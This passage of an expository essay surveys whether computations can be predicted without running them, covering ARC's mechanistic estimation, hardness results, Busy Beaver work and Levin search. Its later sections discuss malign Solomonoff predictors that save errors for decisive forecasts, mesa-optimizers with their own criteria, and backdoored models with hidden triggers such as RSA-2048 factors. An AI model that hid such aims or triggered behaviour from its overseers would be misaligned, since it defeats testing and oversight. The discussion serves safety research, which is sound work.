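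A small network shows how this works and where the error comes from. It has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons that receive x + y and x − y. Each of these sums has mean 0 and variance 2, and the two are independent. After the ReLU rule, each neuron's output has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682. A third neuron receives the first neuron's output minus the second's, which has mean 0 and variance 1.363. If that difference were normally distributed, the third neuron's average output after the ReLU rule would be 0.466. The correct average is 0.399, and the estimate is wrong because the difference is not normally distributed.

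In a wide network, a neuron adds up hundreds of outputs instead of two, and the sum of many weakly related numbers is approximately normally distributed. Higher-order cumulants correct most of the remaining error. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows.

This works only with a correction that Wu and colleagues found by analysing the errors. Two different neurons are usually almost uncorrelated, so rough formulas for their covariance cause little error. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and for that case the same formulas cause an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. They therefore separately calculate the cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When they left out this and a related correction, the method could no longer compete with sampling.

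### Cost and accuracy against sampling

Running one input through a network of width n takes about n² steps per layer, so sampling to a squared error of ε² takes about n²/ε² steps. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes only about n/ε² steps, a factor of n fewer, if ε² is at most about 1/n². With either method, halving the error takes about four times as many steps. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the researchers expect it to extend to others.

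Wu and colleagues tested their method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order 4. To find the correct averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. At width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants were less efficient than sampling.

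The method's squared error seems to grow with depth, roughly like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas depth does not make sampling less accurate. The method also does badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and Wu and colleagues excluded some redundant operations that their current code performs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC attributes this to unoptimised code, which seems fair, but sampling may still be the better choice for now.

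The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's value exceeded 3 in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, their method had a relative error of less than 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. That many sample runs would almost always produce no such event. The method outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about two in 100 million, below which none of the methods did much better than guessing zero.

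### Counting solutions without trying them

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies similar ideas to problems outside neural networks. Each problem is to find the average of a product of many random factors.

- In the halfspace problem, each factor is 1 if a random point lies on a certain side of a random plane through the origin, and 0 otherwise. The average is the share of space that lies on the right side of every plane.
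- In #3-SAT, each factor is a random clause with three entries, which equals 1 if the assignment satisfies it. The average is the share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
- The permanent of a table of 0s and 1s counts the ways of picking one entry from each row, all in different columns, so that every picked entry is 1. Each factor is one of the picked entries.

A crude estimate for #3-SAT treats the clauses as independent. Each clause rules out an eighth of the assignments, so four clauses would leave (7/8)^4, or about 59%. The four-clause formula in the first section leaves 50%, because its clauses all use the same variables and no two rule out the same assignment.

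ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and tracks such overlaps. The exact description of the product would soon become too large, so after each step the method simplifies the description, keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors. It can estimate what will matter because those factors come from a known distribution.

ARC's method roughly matches or beats sampling on random halfspaces and random #3-SAT, up to logarithmic factors, but not yet on permanents. Matching sampling is a much weaker result than solving the formulas. If one assignment in 2^300 satisfies a formula, a sampler and ARC's method can both estimate the share of satisfying assignments as about zero. That estimate is very accurate, but it doesn't show whether the formula has a solution.

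### Networks that have learned something

The networks people use are trained, so it matters whether mechanistic estimates work after training. ARC's method relies on the weights being random, which keeps the higher-order cumulants small. Training can make a few of them large, and a method that drops those will miss what the network has learned. ARC thinks the estimator will need advice on which cumulants to track, and hopes to update this advice along with the weights during training.

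In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* illustrates the difficulty for networks in which all the weights are trained. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

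The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. It divides the possible inputs into a few regions, and its output follows a simple linear formula in each. ARC checked the regions one by one and worked out that the model errs about once in 13,000 lists, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to discover. For a model with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched sampling.

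With 432 parameters and lists of ten numbers, there are too many regions to check, and large language models have billions of times as many parameters. ARC found out what several neurons do, including one that approximately stores the largest number so far. But ARC couldn't use this partial understanding to estimate the model's accuracy as well as a sampler does. It has published the problem as a challenge, and would regard a solution for most of its larger models as a major breakthrough.

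The general conjecture is very strong when applied to trained systems. Wu and colleagues note that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths and weaknesses.

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned in 2026 to lead it. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a process like training could find explanations for what training has produced. He gives this less than even odds. At present, he writes, anyone who wants to know how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of random maths problem can only run it and count. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving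 its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Because he has chosen to work on the project, this estimate is unlikely to be too pessimistic.

### Networks that encode a formula

No method can be expected to beat sampling on every network, because a small network can encode a satisfiability problem (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025, *Computational math with neural networks is hard*). Their result applies even to algorithms that can read all the weights.

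The construction turns a formula with n variables into a ReLU network whose n inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Its main component is a ramp built from two neurons. The ramp outputs 0 for inputs up to 1/2, then rises in a straight line to 1 at a point just above 1/2, say 0.51, and stays at 1 for larger inputs.

1. The first hidden layer applies a ramp to every entry in every clause. For the entry "a" the ramp receives the input a, and for "not a" it receives 1 − a.
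2. The second hidden layer adds up the results for each clause and applies another ramp. The clause gets the value 1 if at least one of its entries has the value 1.
3. The third hidden layer starts from 1, subtracts the amount by which each clause falls short of 1, and applies a last ramp. The output is 1 if every clause has the value 1.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, rounding each number in any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that fails some clause. Before rounding, every entry in that clause was at most 1/2, so its ramp gave 0. The clause therefore gets the value 0, and so does the output. Since this holds for every input, the network's average output is exactly 0.

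If an assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 whenever each input is within 0.49 of the corresponding value in that assignment. A random input meets this condition with probability 0.49^n, so the average output is at least 0.49^n. Anyone who can distinguish this average from 0 can decide whether the formula is satisfiable. A sampler needs roughly 2^n runs to make this distinction, about as many as there are assignments to try.

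A sampler's error falls like 1/N^(1/2), where N is its running time. If another algorithm's error fell faster, like 1/N^γ with γ above 1/2, it could distinguish the two cases in about 2^(n/(2γ)) steps. With γ = 1, that is 2^(n/2), the square root of the number of assignments.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) rules this out. It concerns k-SAT, satisfiability with at most k entries per clause. For every fixed k, known algorithms are faster than trying all 2^n assignments. Uwe Schöning's algorithm takes about 1.33^n steps for k = 3, but about 1.8^n for k = 10. According to SETH, this advantage disappears as k grows, whatever the algorithm. Feischl and colleagues conclude that, under SETH, no algorithm converges at a better rate than sampling on every network with three hidden layers. They also show that sampling achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound can't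 be improved.

However, SETH implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the algorithms of October 2026 appear to refute. If those algorithms are correct, SETH is false too, and the theorem no longer shows that sampling's rate is the best possible. The new algorithms only decide whether formulas have solutions, so they don't provide a better way of averaging networks. The construction doesn't depend on SETH, and it still gives a weaker limit. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can compute the average of every such network to 2n binary digits in time polynomial in the size of the network.

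### Every network or a random one

ARC's results are compatible with SETH. The lower bound applies to algorithms that work on every network, including networks built to encode hard formulas. Wu and colleagues measure the average error over random weights, which are extremely unlikely to encode such a formula. Feischl and colleagues ask whether some useful class of networks allows faster methods, and they show that networks with a single hidden layer do. Wide random networks may also allow faster methods, though they are not useful networks.

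The two results also concern different levels of accuracy. A formula with 300 variables and a thousand clauses gives a network with about 9,000 neurons, but the two possible averages may differ by only about 10^-93. The theorems of Wu and colleagues cover errors that shrink as a fixed power of the width. They leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on a network of fixed width as the permitted error goes to zero.

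The lower bound also doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which only asks an estimator to match sampling. An estimator with a suitable explanation can beat sampling even on these networks. If the formula is satisfiable, the explanation could contain an assignment that satisfies it. Otherwise, it could just be the claim that no such assignment exists, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation. But somebody has to find the explanation first, and for a network built from an arbitrary formula, that means solving the formula.

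## Whether hard cases are rare among the searches people run

Many of the hard cases in the earlier sections were constructed to prove theorems, for example by building a circuit into a linear program or turning a formula into a network. These theorems show that hard cases exist, but not how often they occur. For halting, satisfiability and local search, most of the evidence suggests that hard cases are rare, though this depends a good deal on which cases one counts.

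### Most random Turing machines are easy

Halting is undecidable, but a program that is allowed to answer "don't know" could still settle most cases. To measure the fraction it settles, we need a way to draw programs at random. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) use Turing machines with n states and a tape that has a left end but no right end. For each state and each symbol under the head (0 or 1), an instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be a special halt state. Drawing all 2n instructions at random gives a random machine.

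In 2006, Hamkins and Miasnikov published a theorem about a program that tries to determine whether a Turing machine halts. The program runs a machine with n states for up to n steps, and answers as soon as the machine halts or its head falls off the left end of the tape. If the machine returns to an earlier state first, the program gives up. They proved that the share of machines on which it gives up approaches zero as n grows.

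When a machine enters a state for the first time, its head is equally likely to go left or right next. A machine with many states takes a long time to return to an old one, and until then its head moves as if by coin tosses. A head that starts at the left end and moves like this will eventually step off it, with probability 1. But by a rough calculation, the program gives no answer for about 10% of machines with 5,000 states, and that share falls to 1% only at about 50 million states.

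This is a modest result, because nearly all of these machines fall off the tape before doing anything of interest. In another standard model, the tape has no ends, so the head can't fall off. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether any program can settle even a majority of machines. They guarantee only 13.5%, the share of large machines with no instruction that leads to the halt state.

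*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes an invented version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text is blank. People could still write any C++ program in it by adding spaces. But almost every text halts at once, so a trivial test settles almost every case, even though it is useless for the programs anyone would write. Valmari calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result".

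### Languages in which the errors can't vanish

Valmari also surveys theorems by Nancy Lynch and by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler that point the other way. Suppose that for every program in a language, a fixed share of all programs of each large size halt on the same inputs as it does. For any halting tester T, Turing's argument gives a program that does the opposite of what T answers when the program is given its own text as input. Every program that halts on the same inputs also does the opposite of what T answers when given its own text, so T fails on at least a fixed share of the programs of each large size.

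Lynch's theorem concerns languages into which one can translate any other language with a constant number of extra bits. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves results of this kind by counting.

1. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs in parallel until H of them have halted, and then knows that the rest never will.
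2. That person can now write down a text that none of these programs outputs. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, a program of fewer than n bits could do the same, and would output a text that no such program outputs. So H has no such description.
3. Suppose that a tester is wrong on at most one program in 2^d. The number of programs that it classifies as halting is then close to H, and gives roughly the first d binary digits of H.
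4. To describe H, one then needs only the other n − d digits and a few bits to specify d. By step 2 this is impossible if d is large, so the tester must be wrong on more than some fixed share of programs.

In both arguments the fixed share can be tiny. If a compiler ignores everything after the end of a program, the equivalents of a 1,000-bit program include every text that starts with it, which may be only one text in 2^1000. The theorems therefore rule out error rates that fall to zero, but they don't rule out a tester whose errors nobody would ever encounter. Valmari proves that for programs without input in such a language, testers can achieve any error rate above zero. Most long texts are short programs followed by text that the compiler ignores, so a finite table of short programs covers nearly all of them.

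### Waiting for a program to stop

A tester could also just run the program for a long time. Calude and Stay argue in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that an N-bit program still running after a certain computable number of steps will probably never stop. They reason that a program that stops is a short description of when it stops. Most large numbers have no short description, so the times at which an N-bit program can stop become very sparse after roughly 2^(2N) steps.

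A program that is still running may well stop at one of those sparse moments, so their sparseness doesn't make it unlikely to stop. Calude and Stay obtain a probability by also drawing the time at random from a distribution fixed in advance, and any such distribution makes very late times rare. Without assuming such a distribution, Bienvenu and colleagues ask how long one must wait until the programs that are still running but will eventually halt make up less than one in 2^k of all programs up to a given length. As k increases, that time grows faster than any computable function.

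Calude and Stay don't claim that their method is practical. They cite a 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and would require a waiting time of more than 2^6968 steps.

### A census of the five-state machines

For very small machines, people can check every case. In 1962 Tibor Radó posed a version of the Busy Beaver problem when he asked for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before halting. Anyone who knows this number for five states can tell whether any such five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps.

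There are 21^10, or about 17 trillion, five-state machines. Many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that they never reach. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) removes such duplicates, leaving 181,385,789 machines. The researchers settled nearly all of these with deciders, which are programs that take a machine and output "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown" (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). Each decider recognises a particular type of behaviour, and the researchers applied them one after another.

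Almost all of the deciders work like the loop invariants in proof-carrying code. A decider looks for a simply described set of situations (combinations of state, head position and tape contents) that includes the starting one. If no situation in the set is a halt, and every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set, the machine runs forever. One such technique, an improved version of a method Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, settled slightly more than 99.87% of the machines that don't simply fall into a loop.

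The deciders failed on 13 machines, about one in 14 million, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, a proof checker.

The volunteers finished the proof in 2024. The maximum is 47,176,870 steps, reached by a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state machines, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

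### Antihydra and the six-state machines

At least one six-state machine seems to be hard for mathematical reasons. The volunteers identified it in June 2024 and named it Antihydra. In effect it keeps two numbers, starting with a = 8 and b = 0. In each round, b goes up by 2 if a is even and down by 1 if a is odd. Then a grows by half, rounded down. So a runs through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on, while b runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 5 and so on. The machine halts if b ever falls below zero.

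If a were even or odd at random, with equal probability, b would rise by half a unit per round on average. Once b reached 1,000, its chance of ever falling below zero would be about 10^-209. This is a strong reason to expect that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody can prove that a behaves this way. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026), a page on the volunteers' wiki, compares the question to the Collatz problem, which has been open since the 1930s. The Collatz problem asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1.

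Progress on the other six-state machines has been quick. bbchallenge listed 1,458,704 unsettled machines in May 2023 and 18,560 a year later. Part of the drop came from deciders written for five-state machines, which reduced one list from 181,851 machines to 35,788. Ligocki (2025), in *TMBR*, reports 1,416 unsettled machines in November 2025. A later count by bbchallenge gives 608, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately.

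The census is good evidence that general methods can settle nearly all very small programs. But the small proportion of hard cases can mislead. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine that looks for a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Such machines must be a tiny share of those their size, but they are among the few anyone has a reason to care about.

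### Random formulas near the threshold

The usual test case for satisfiability is random 3-SAT. Each clause contains three different variables drawn at random, and each variable has a "not" in front of it with probability 1/2. The number of clauses per variable matters most. Large formulas with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with more nearly never do. Physicists calculated this threshold by methods that aren't fully rigorous. Mathematicians have proved only that large formulas nearly always have a solution below about 3.52 clauses per variable and nearly never have one above about 4.49.

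Well away from the threshold, prediction is easy. An assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. With 600 variables and six clauses per variable, this average is below 10^-28. A predictor could therefore answer "no solution" without reading the formula and almost never be wrong. Proving that answer for a given formula may still be infeasible, because Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for nearly all large formulas of this density, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long.

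At the threshold, about half of the formulas have a solution, and the solvers that always give a definite answer take longest. The average number of solutions doesn't help predict whether a formula there has one. With 600 variables the average is about 10^32, even though about half of the formulas have no solution, because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them.

In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* (2012), Lin Xu, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown trained classifiers to predict whether formulas with 100 to 600 variables were satisfiable. The classifiers used features computable in polynomial time, including some from a linear program in which the variables may take any value between 0 and 1. The classifiers were right about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their accuracy didn't decline as the formulas got larger. A decision tree that used just two features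 and was trained only on the smallest formulas did almost as well.

In 2020 Chris Cameron, Rex Chen, Jason Hartford and Leyton-Brown used a neural network that read formulas directly to predict whether a solution exists. It was 84% accurate on 600-variable formulas, and a network trained only on 100-variable formulas still reached 81% on the large ones. This is a shortcut, because solvers needed hours for the large formulas, while the network's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. But the network was wrong about one formula in six, and it did not predict which solution a search would return.

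These predictions also depend on the formulas being random. The formula about Pythagorean triples has only about three clauses per variable. A random formula of that size and density would almost certainly have a solution, but this one has none, so the threshold gives the wrong prediction for a formula that people wanted to solve.

### Searches that noise makes quick

The simplex method can take exponentially many steps, but in practice it is usually fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain this. They considered the worst possible linear program, changed its numbers slightly by adding random noise, and studied how many steps the method then takes on average. They proved that for one pivoting rule this average is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the noise.

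Their original bound was proportional to 1/σ^30, so noise a hundred times smaller would make it 10^60 times larger. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts proved a bound on the number of steps proportional to d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) / σ^(1/2), for d variables and n constraints. The same reduction in noise makes this bound only 10 times larger. They also proved that no pivoting rule can substantially improve the dependence on σ.

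A similar argument works for local search. An example is local max-cut on a network of 100 nodes with four links each, 200 links in all, and link weights between −1 and 1. Suppose noise makes each weight equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.1.

1. When a node changes groups, the total changes by the sum of its four weights, each with a plus or a minus sign. That allows 16 values per node, or 1,600 in all.
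2. Each of these values lies between 0 and ε with probability at most 10ε. If ε is 1/1,600,000, there is at least a 99% chance that none of them does.
3. In that case, every improvement is at least ε. The total can't rise by more than 200, so the search ends within 320 million steps, although there are 2^100 candidates.

Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024) develop this idea into a general method in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*. Their bounds hold for any starting candidate and any pivoting rule. For local max-cut, the average number of steps is polynomial if the number of links per node grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size. They prove similar results for the travelling salesman problem, where each step replaces a few roads in a tour.

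Smoothed analysis shows that the search itself is quick, not that its result can be predicted without running it. When a search is quick, hardly anyone needs a predictor, because they can run the search in isolation and check the result before using it. For someone who wants to approve a delivery plan, this works as well as a prediction.

The method fits real linear programs imperfectly, because most of their numbers are zeros that mark unrelated quantities, and noise would change them all. It also requires numbers that can change slightly, and a 3-SAT formula has none. The bounds don't apply to problems in which somebody has chosen every number exactly, as Fearnley and Savani did when they made the simplex method run a circuit.

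### Searches that people choose because they are hard

People search for delivery plans and staff schedules because they need them, whether or not they are hard to find. For these searches, the evidence supports the view that hard cases are rare. But people run other searches precisely because no shortcut is known. Bitcoin miners look for a number that a hash function turns into a value starting with many zeros. The network adjusts the number of zeros so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. This makes the average waiting time predictable, but nobody knows how to predict the winning number with much less computation than trying candidates takes. Much of modern encryption similarly relies on problems being hard in typical cases, such as factoring the product of two large random primes.

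Mathematicians also tend to run searches on questions that existing theory has not settled, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so their searches include more hard cases than a random sample would.

When the candidates are programs, the evidence is even weaker. Random Turing machines are easy to predict because in nearly all of them the head runs off the end of the tape, but a search for useful programs would reject those machines. The remaining programs could be much harder to predict than average, or easier if useful programs tend to have regular structure. Neither the theorems about random programs nor the census can settle this, because both count all programs of a given size rather than only those a search would select.

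The Busy Beaver contest is a search over programs, scored by the number of steps each takes before halting. The best six-state machine so far, found in June 2025, runs for more steps than the value of a tower of exponents 2^2^2…, whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could run it that long, but the contestants know that it halts because they found a shortcut for this particular machine.

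## Whether strong searches steer towards hard cases

The machines that win the Busy Beaver contest are very different from random ones. Some people who doubt that typical-case results are reassuring argue that whatever a search finds will likewise be atypical, because the search selected it.

The more demanding the search criterion, the less we can infer from the rarity of hard cases. Suppose a share h of all candidates is hard to predict and a share a meets the criterion. Then at most a share h/a of the candidates that meet the criterion is hard. If one candidate in a billion is hard and one in a thousand meets the criterion, at most one in a million of those that meet it is hard. But if only one in a trillion meets the criterion, h/a is 1,000, which sets no limit, so every candidate the search could return might be hard.

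This doesn't show that the results of demanding searches are hard to predict. If the criterion is unrelated to difficulty, one in a billion of the acceptable candidates is still hard. So the argument depends on whether the criterion favours hard candidates, and it is most worrying when the candidates are programs.

### Running every program at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that searches through all programs. Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* how it works for any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly.

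1. Give each program a share of the computing time that depends on its length. A program of l bits gets 2^-l of the total. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program's text is the beginning of another's.
2. Run all the programs side by side. A program that never stops uses up only its own share.
3. Whenever a program outputs something, check whether it solves the problem. If it doesn't, discard it and continue.
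4. Stop at the first correct answer.

If some program of l bits finds an answer in t steps, including the check, the search succeeds within about 2^l × t steps, even if nobody knows the program beforehand. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds after about a billion search steps. A 30-bit program that needs only ten steps would take about 11 billion, so the search finds the shorter program first. Each extra bit lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time.

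For a fixed program, 2^l is a constant, so Levin's search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor. For a 300-bit program that constant is 2^300, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* concludes that the method is not applicable in this form. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov also found the idea too abstract. Levin suspects that the constants could be much smaller in a language that wastes no bits. He thinks human brains must contain some efficient, general way of guessing, because they evolved for life in the trees and can still prove theorems. It is an open question whether a problem like satisfiability has an algorithm so good that no other can beat it tenfold on infinitely many inputs.

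### When the result is a program

Levin's search can return the program that found the answer, so that people can reuse it on other inputs. Or the answer itself can be a program, such as the first one that passes a set of tests. Either way, someone who wants to approve the result has to know what the program will do.

No general method can determine whether the program a search returns will ever do harm, even when we know exactly which program that will be. For example, a search for a text identical to that of a program N always ends, and it returns N's text. The result will do harm if and only if N will, and by Rice's theorem no method can decide that for every N.

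That criterion is artificial, since nobody searches for a text they already have. With an ordinary criterion, such as passing 1,000 tests, we know how the resulting program behaves on the tested inputs, but it could do anything on others. Levin's search gives some protection because it favours short programs. If a harmful addition makes a working program 50 bits longer, the original gets 2^50 times as much computing time and will almost certainly finish first. This preference doesn't help if the shortest program that passes the tests does something harmful on untested inputs.

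A full specification removes the problem. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs as well as programs, and only runs a program once it has found a proof that the program computes the specified function, so the output is correct on every input, whichever program it uses. Apart from some overheads, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with a proven time limit. One of the overheads is a constant that Hutter calls "tremendous". The method also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, as Hutter says, and these include most of what people want from AI.

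### Predictors with aims of their own

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that a search for the simplest predictor could return a program with aims of its own. His argument concerns a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting any sequence of data, such as the bits from a camera. The method gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It discards programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that no computer can carry out the method exactly and that the weights depend on the choice of programming language.

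One might expect the heaviest surviving program to be an accurate model of the world. Christiano describes a competitor:

1. An honest model of the camera's data has to describe the laws of physics and also where in the universe the camera is. The camera's location may take many bits.
2. Another program describes only some simple universe and a rule for reading bits out of it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, points to Conway's Game of Life, where very simple rules lead to rich behaviour. Intelligent beings could evolve in such a universe without the program having to describe them.
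3. These beings might work out that somebody elsewhere is using Solomonoff's method to make important decisions. They could then simulate that person's data and write it wherever the rule reads its bits.
4. Their program predicts correctly and keeps its weight. When a decision matters to them, they change the prediction to influence it.

The argument depends on which description is shorter. Christiano reasons that the beings' strategy adds little length, since a plan that they would adopt with probability 1/1,000 adds only about ten bits. Wyeth (2025) adds in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that beings who care only about decision-makers would look only at places with intelligent life, so their program needs fewer bits to specify the camera's location.

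*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that hidden aims make a theory longer. Ten extra bits of instructions divide the theory's weight by 1,024, and the aims will probably make its predictions worse too. This is a good objection if the search only considers cause-and-effect models, as the paper proposes, because somebody would have to add the aims to the model. In Christiano's scenario, the aims evolve inside a program whose instructions don't specify them.

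*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more damaging objection that the beings can't do what the argument requires. They live inside a computable program, so they can't simulate someone using a method no computer can carry out. They could simulate people using a practical version, but practical methods give more weight to fast programs, and simulating a universe is extremely slow. If it took 10^100 steps, Levin's search would treat the program as if it were 332 bits longer. That penalty might still be smaller than the bits saved on the camera's location, but no real search could run for 10^100 steps.

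Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. He points out, though, that it depends on many conditions. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly soon, and have enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they can never visit. He guesses that the problem doesn't arise in practice.

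In the discussion of his post, one reader suggests a computable version of the method that limits each program's length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most about that program's length in bits. Another reader replies that this bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. If a good program within the limits is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows about 100 forecasts in which the method gave the true outcome only a one-in-a-thousand chance, since each adds about ten bits to the total error. A predictor with aims could save its errors for the forecasts that matter most.

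Such a predictor could also arise without a simulated universe. A reader of the sceptical post points out that a search that already used its computing time perfectly would leave nothing for a cleverer program inside it to improve on, but people rarely build algorithms that efficient.

### Searches that produce searchers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a related claim about machine learning. Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself run searches, using its own criterion. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its main example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people, who make plans and often use contraception.

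A search might favour programs that themselves search. Suppose a firm with 1,000 depots is looking for a program that returns a good route between any two of them. A table of routes would need about half a million entries, while a program that searches a road map can be short. If the firm prefers short programs, it will get a route planner, which needs some criterion for choosing between routes. If the shortest route was also the fastest in every test, a planner that minimises distance and one that minimises time will both pass. The firm finds out which one it has when congestion makes the shortest route slower than another.

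*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same danger for an agent that divides its own thinking into smaller computations. If one of these is a powerful search, it may produce a part that works against the agent as a whole.

Critics can object that a high score doesn't require a search. A network may have learned thousands of rules of thumb, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of searching before it answers. A program that searches also needn't have aims in any worrying sense. The route planner compares roads, but it has no aim of keeping the firm from replacing it. Many different criteria would pass the tests, but that doesn't show how likely training is to find each of them. Hubinger and his co-authors said that they were describing a possibility and that its likelihood was still unknown.

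### Watching training instead of only testing its result

Under standard assumptions, people can use cryptography to build programs with rare behaviour that no efficient test reveals. If a search could return one of these programs, testing the result would not be enough to rule out such behaviour.

However, somebody who watches the search knows more than somebody who receives only its result. For example, the person who hides a trigger in a program knows what it is, even if nobody else can find it. ARC builds on this in a second version of its matching sampling principle, "train and explain". The main version is only that a good enough explanation of a network exists, while this one adds that somebody can find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

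Let T be any training procedure, which turns a random seed s into a network's parameters. The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. According to the principle, there is an explaining procedure E that receives the same seed, takes at most a constant times as long as T, and returns an explanation. An estimator given this explanation must match sampling as before, except that its error is now averaged over random seeds as well as random contexts. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining together take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

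Averaging over seeds makes the principle easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee, because an estimator could meet the condition and still be badly wrong about the network that one seed in a million produces.

In an example from ARC, a training procedure tries random parameters until it finds an unlucky setting, one whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. If the average outputs of random settings cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of a million will be about 0.55. Nothing in that setting's structure explains the difference, so someone who sees only the parameters will estimate 0.5. E has observed all million attempts, so it can report that the setting was chosen for its high average output.

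The estimator has to use this claim from E without checking it, because E has no short proof of it. ARC accepts this. Checking the claim would multiply the estimator's running time by about the number of parameters, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

Levin's search would be a harder test of the principle. Gradient descent builds a network gradually, and ARC hopes that E can build its explanation alongside. In Levin's search, the winning program appears all at once, and the record shows little except that other programs failed. E has about 2^l steps for a program of l bits, which is enough to list every explanation of l bits. But if the right explanation is twice as long, listing all explanations of that length takes 2^(2l) steps, and E would still have to recognise the right one. ARC raises a similar worry about one of its own approaches, in which the explanation is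 a compressed version of the network and it is unclear whether E would have time to find the compression.

In another of ARC's examples, a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody has publicly identified these primes, so testers can't write such an input and will never see the behaviour, but somebody may factor the number later. ARC wants to be able to train the behaviour away without knowing the primes.

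This is conceivable because people can describe inputs that they can't produce, such as "two primes whose product is RSA-2048". An estimator that analysed the model might find the part that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with RSA-2048. It could then deduce that the comparison succeeds on every such input and that the catastrophic behaviour follows. Training could reduce that estimate as it normally reduces a measured error. ARC hasn't shown how to do this for a real network.

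### A conjecture about coincidences

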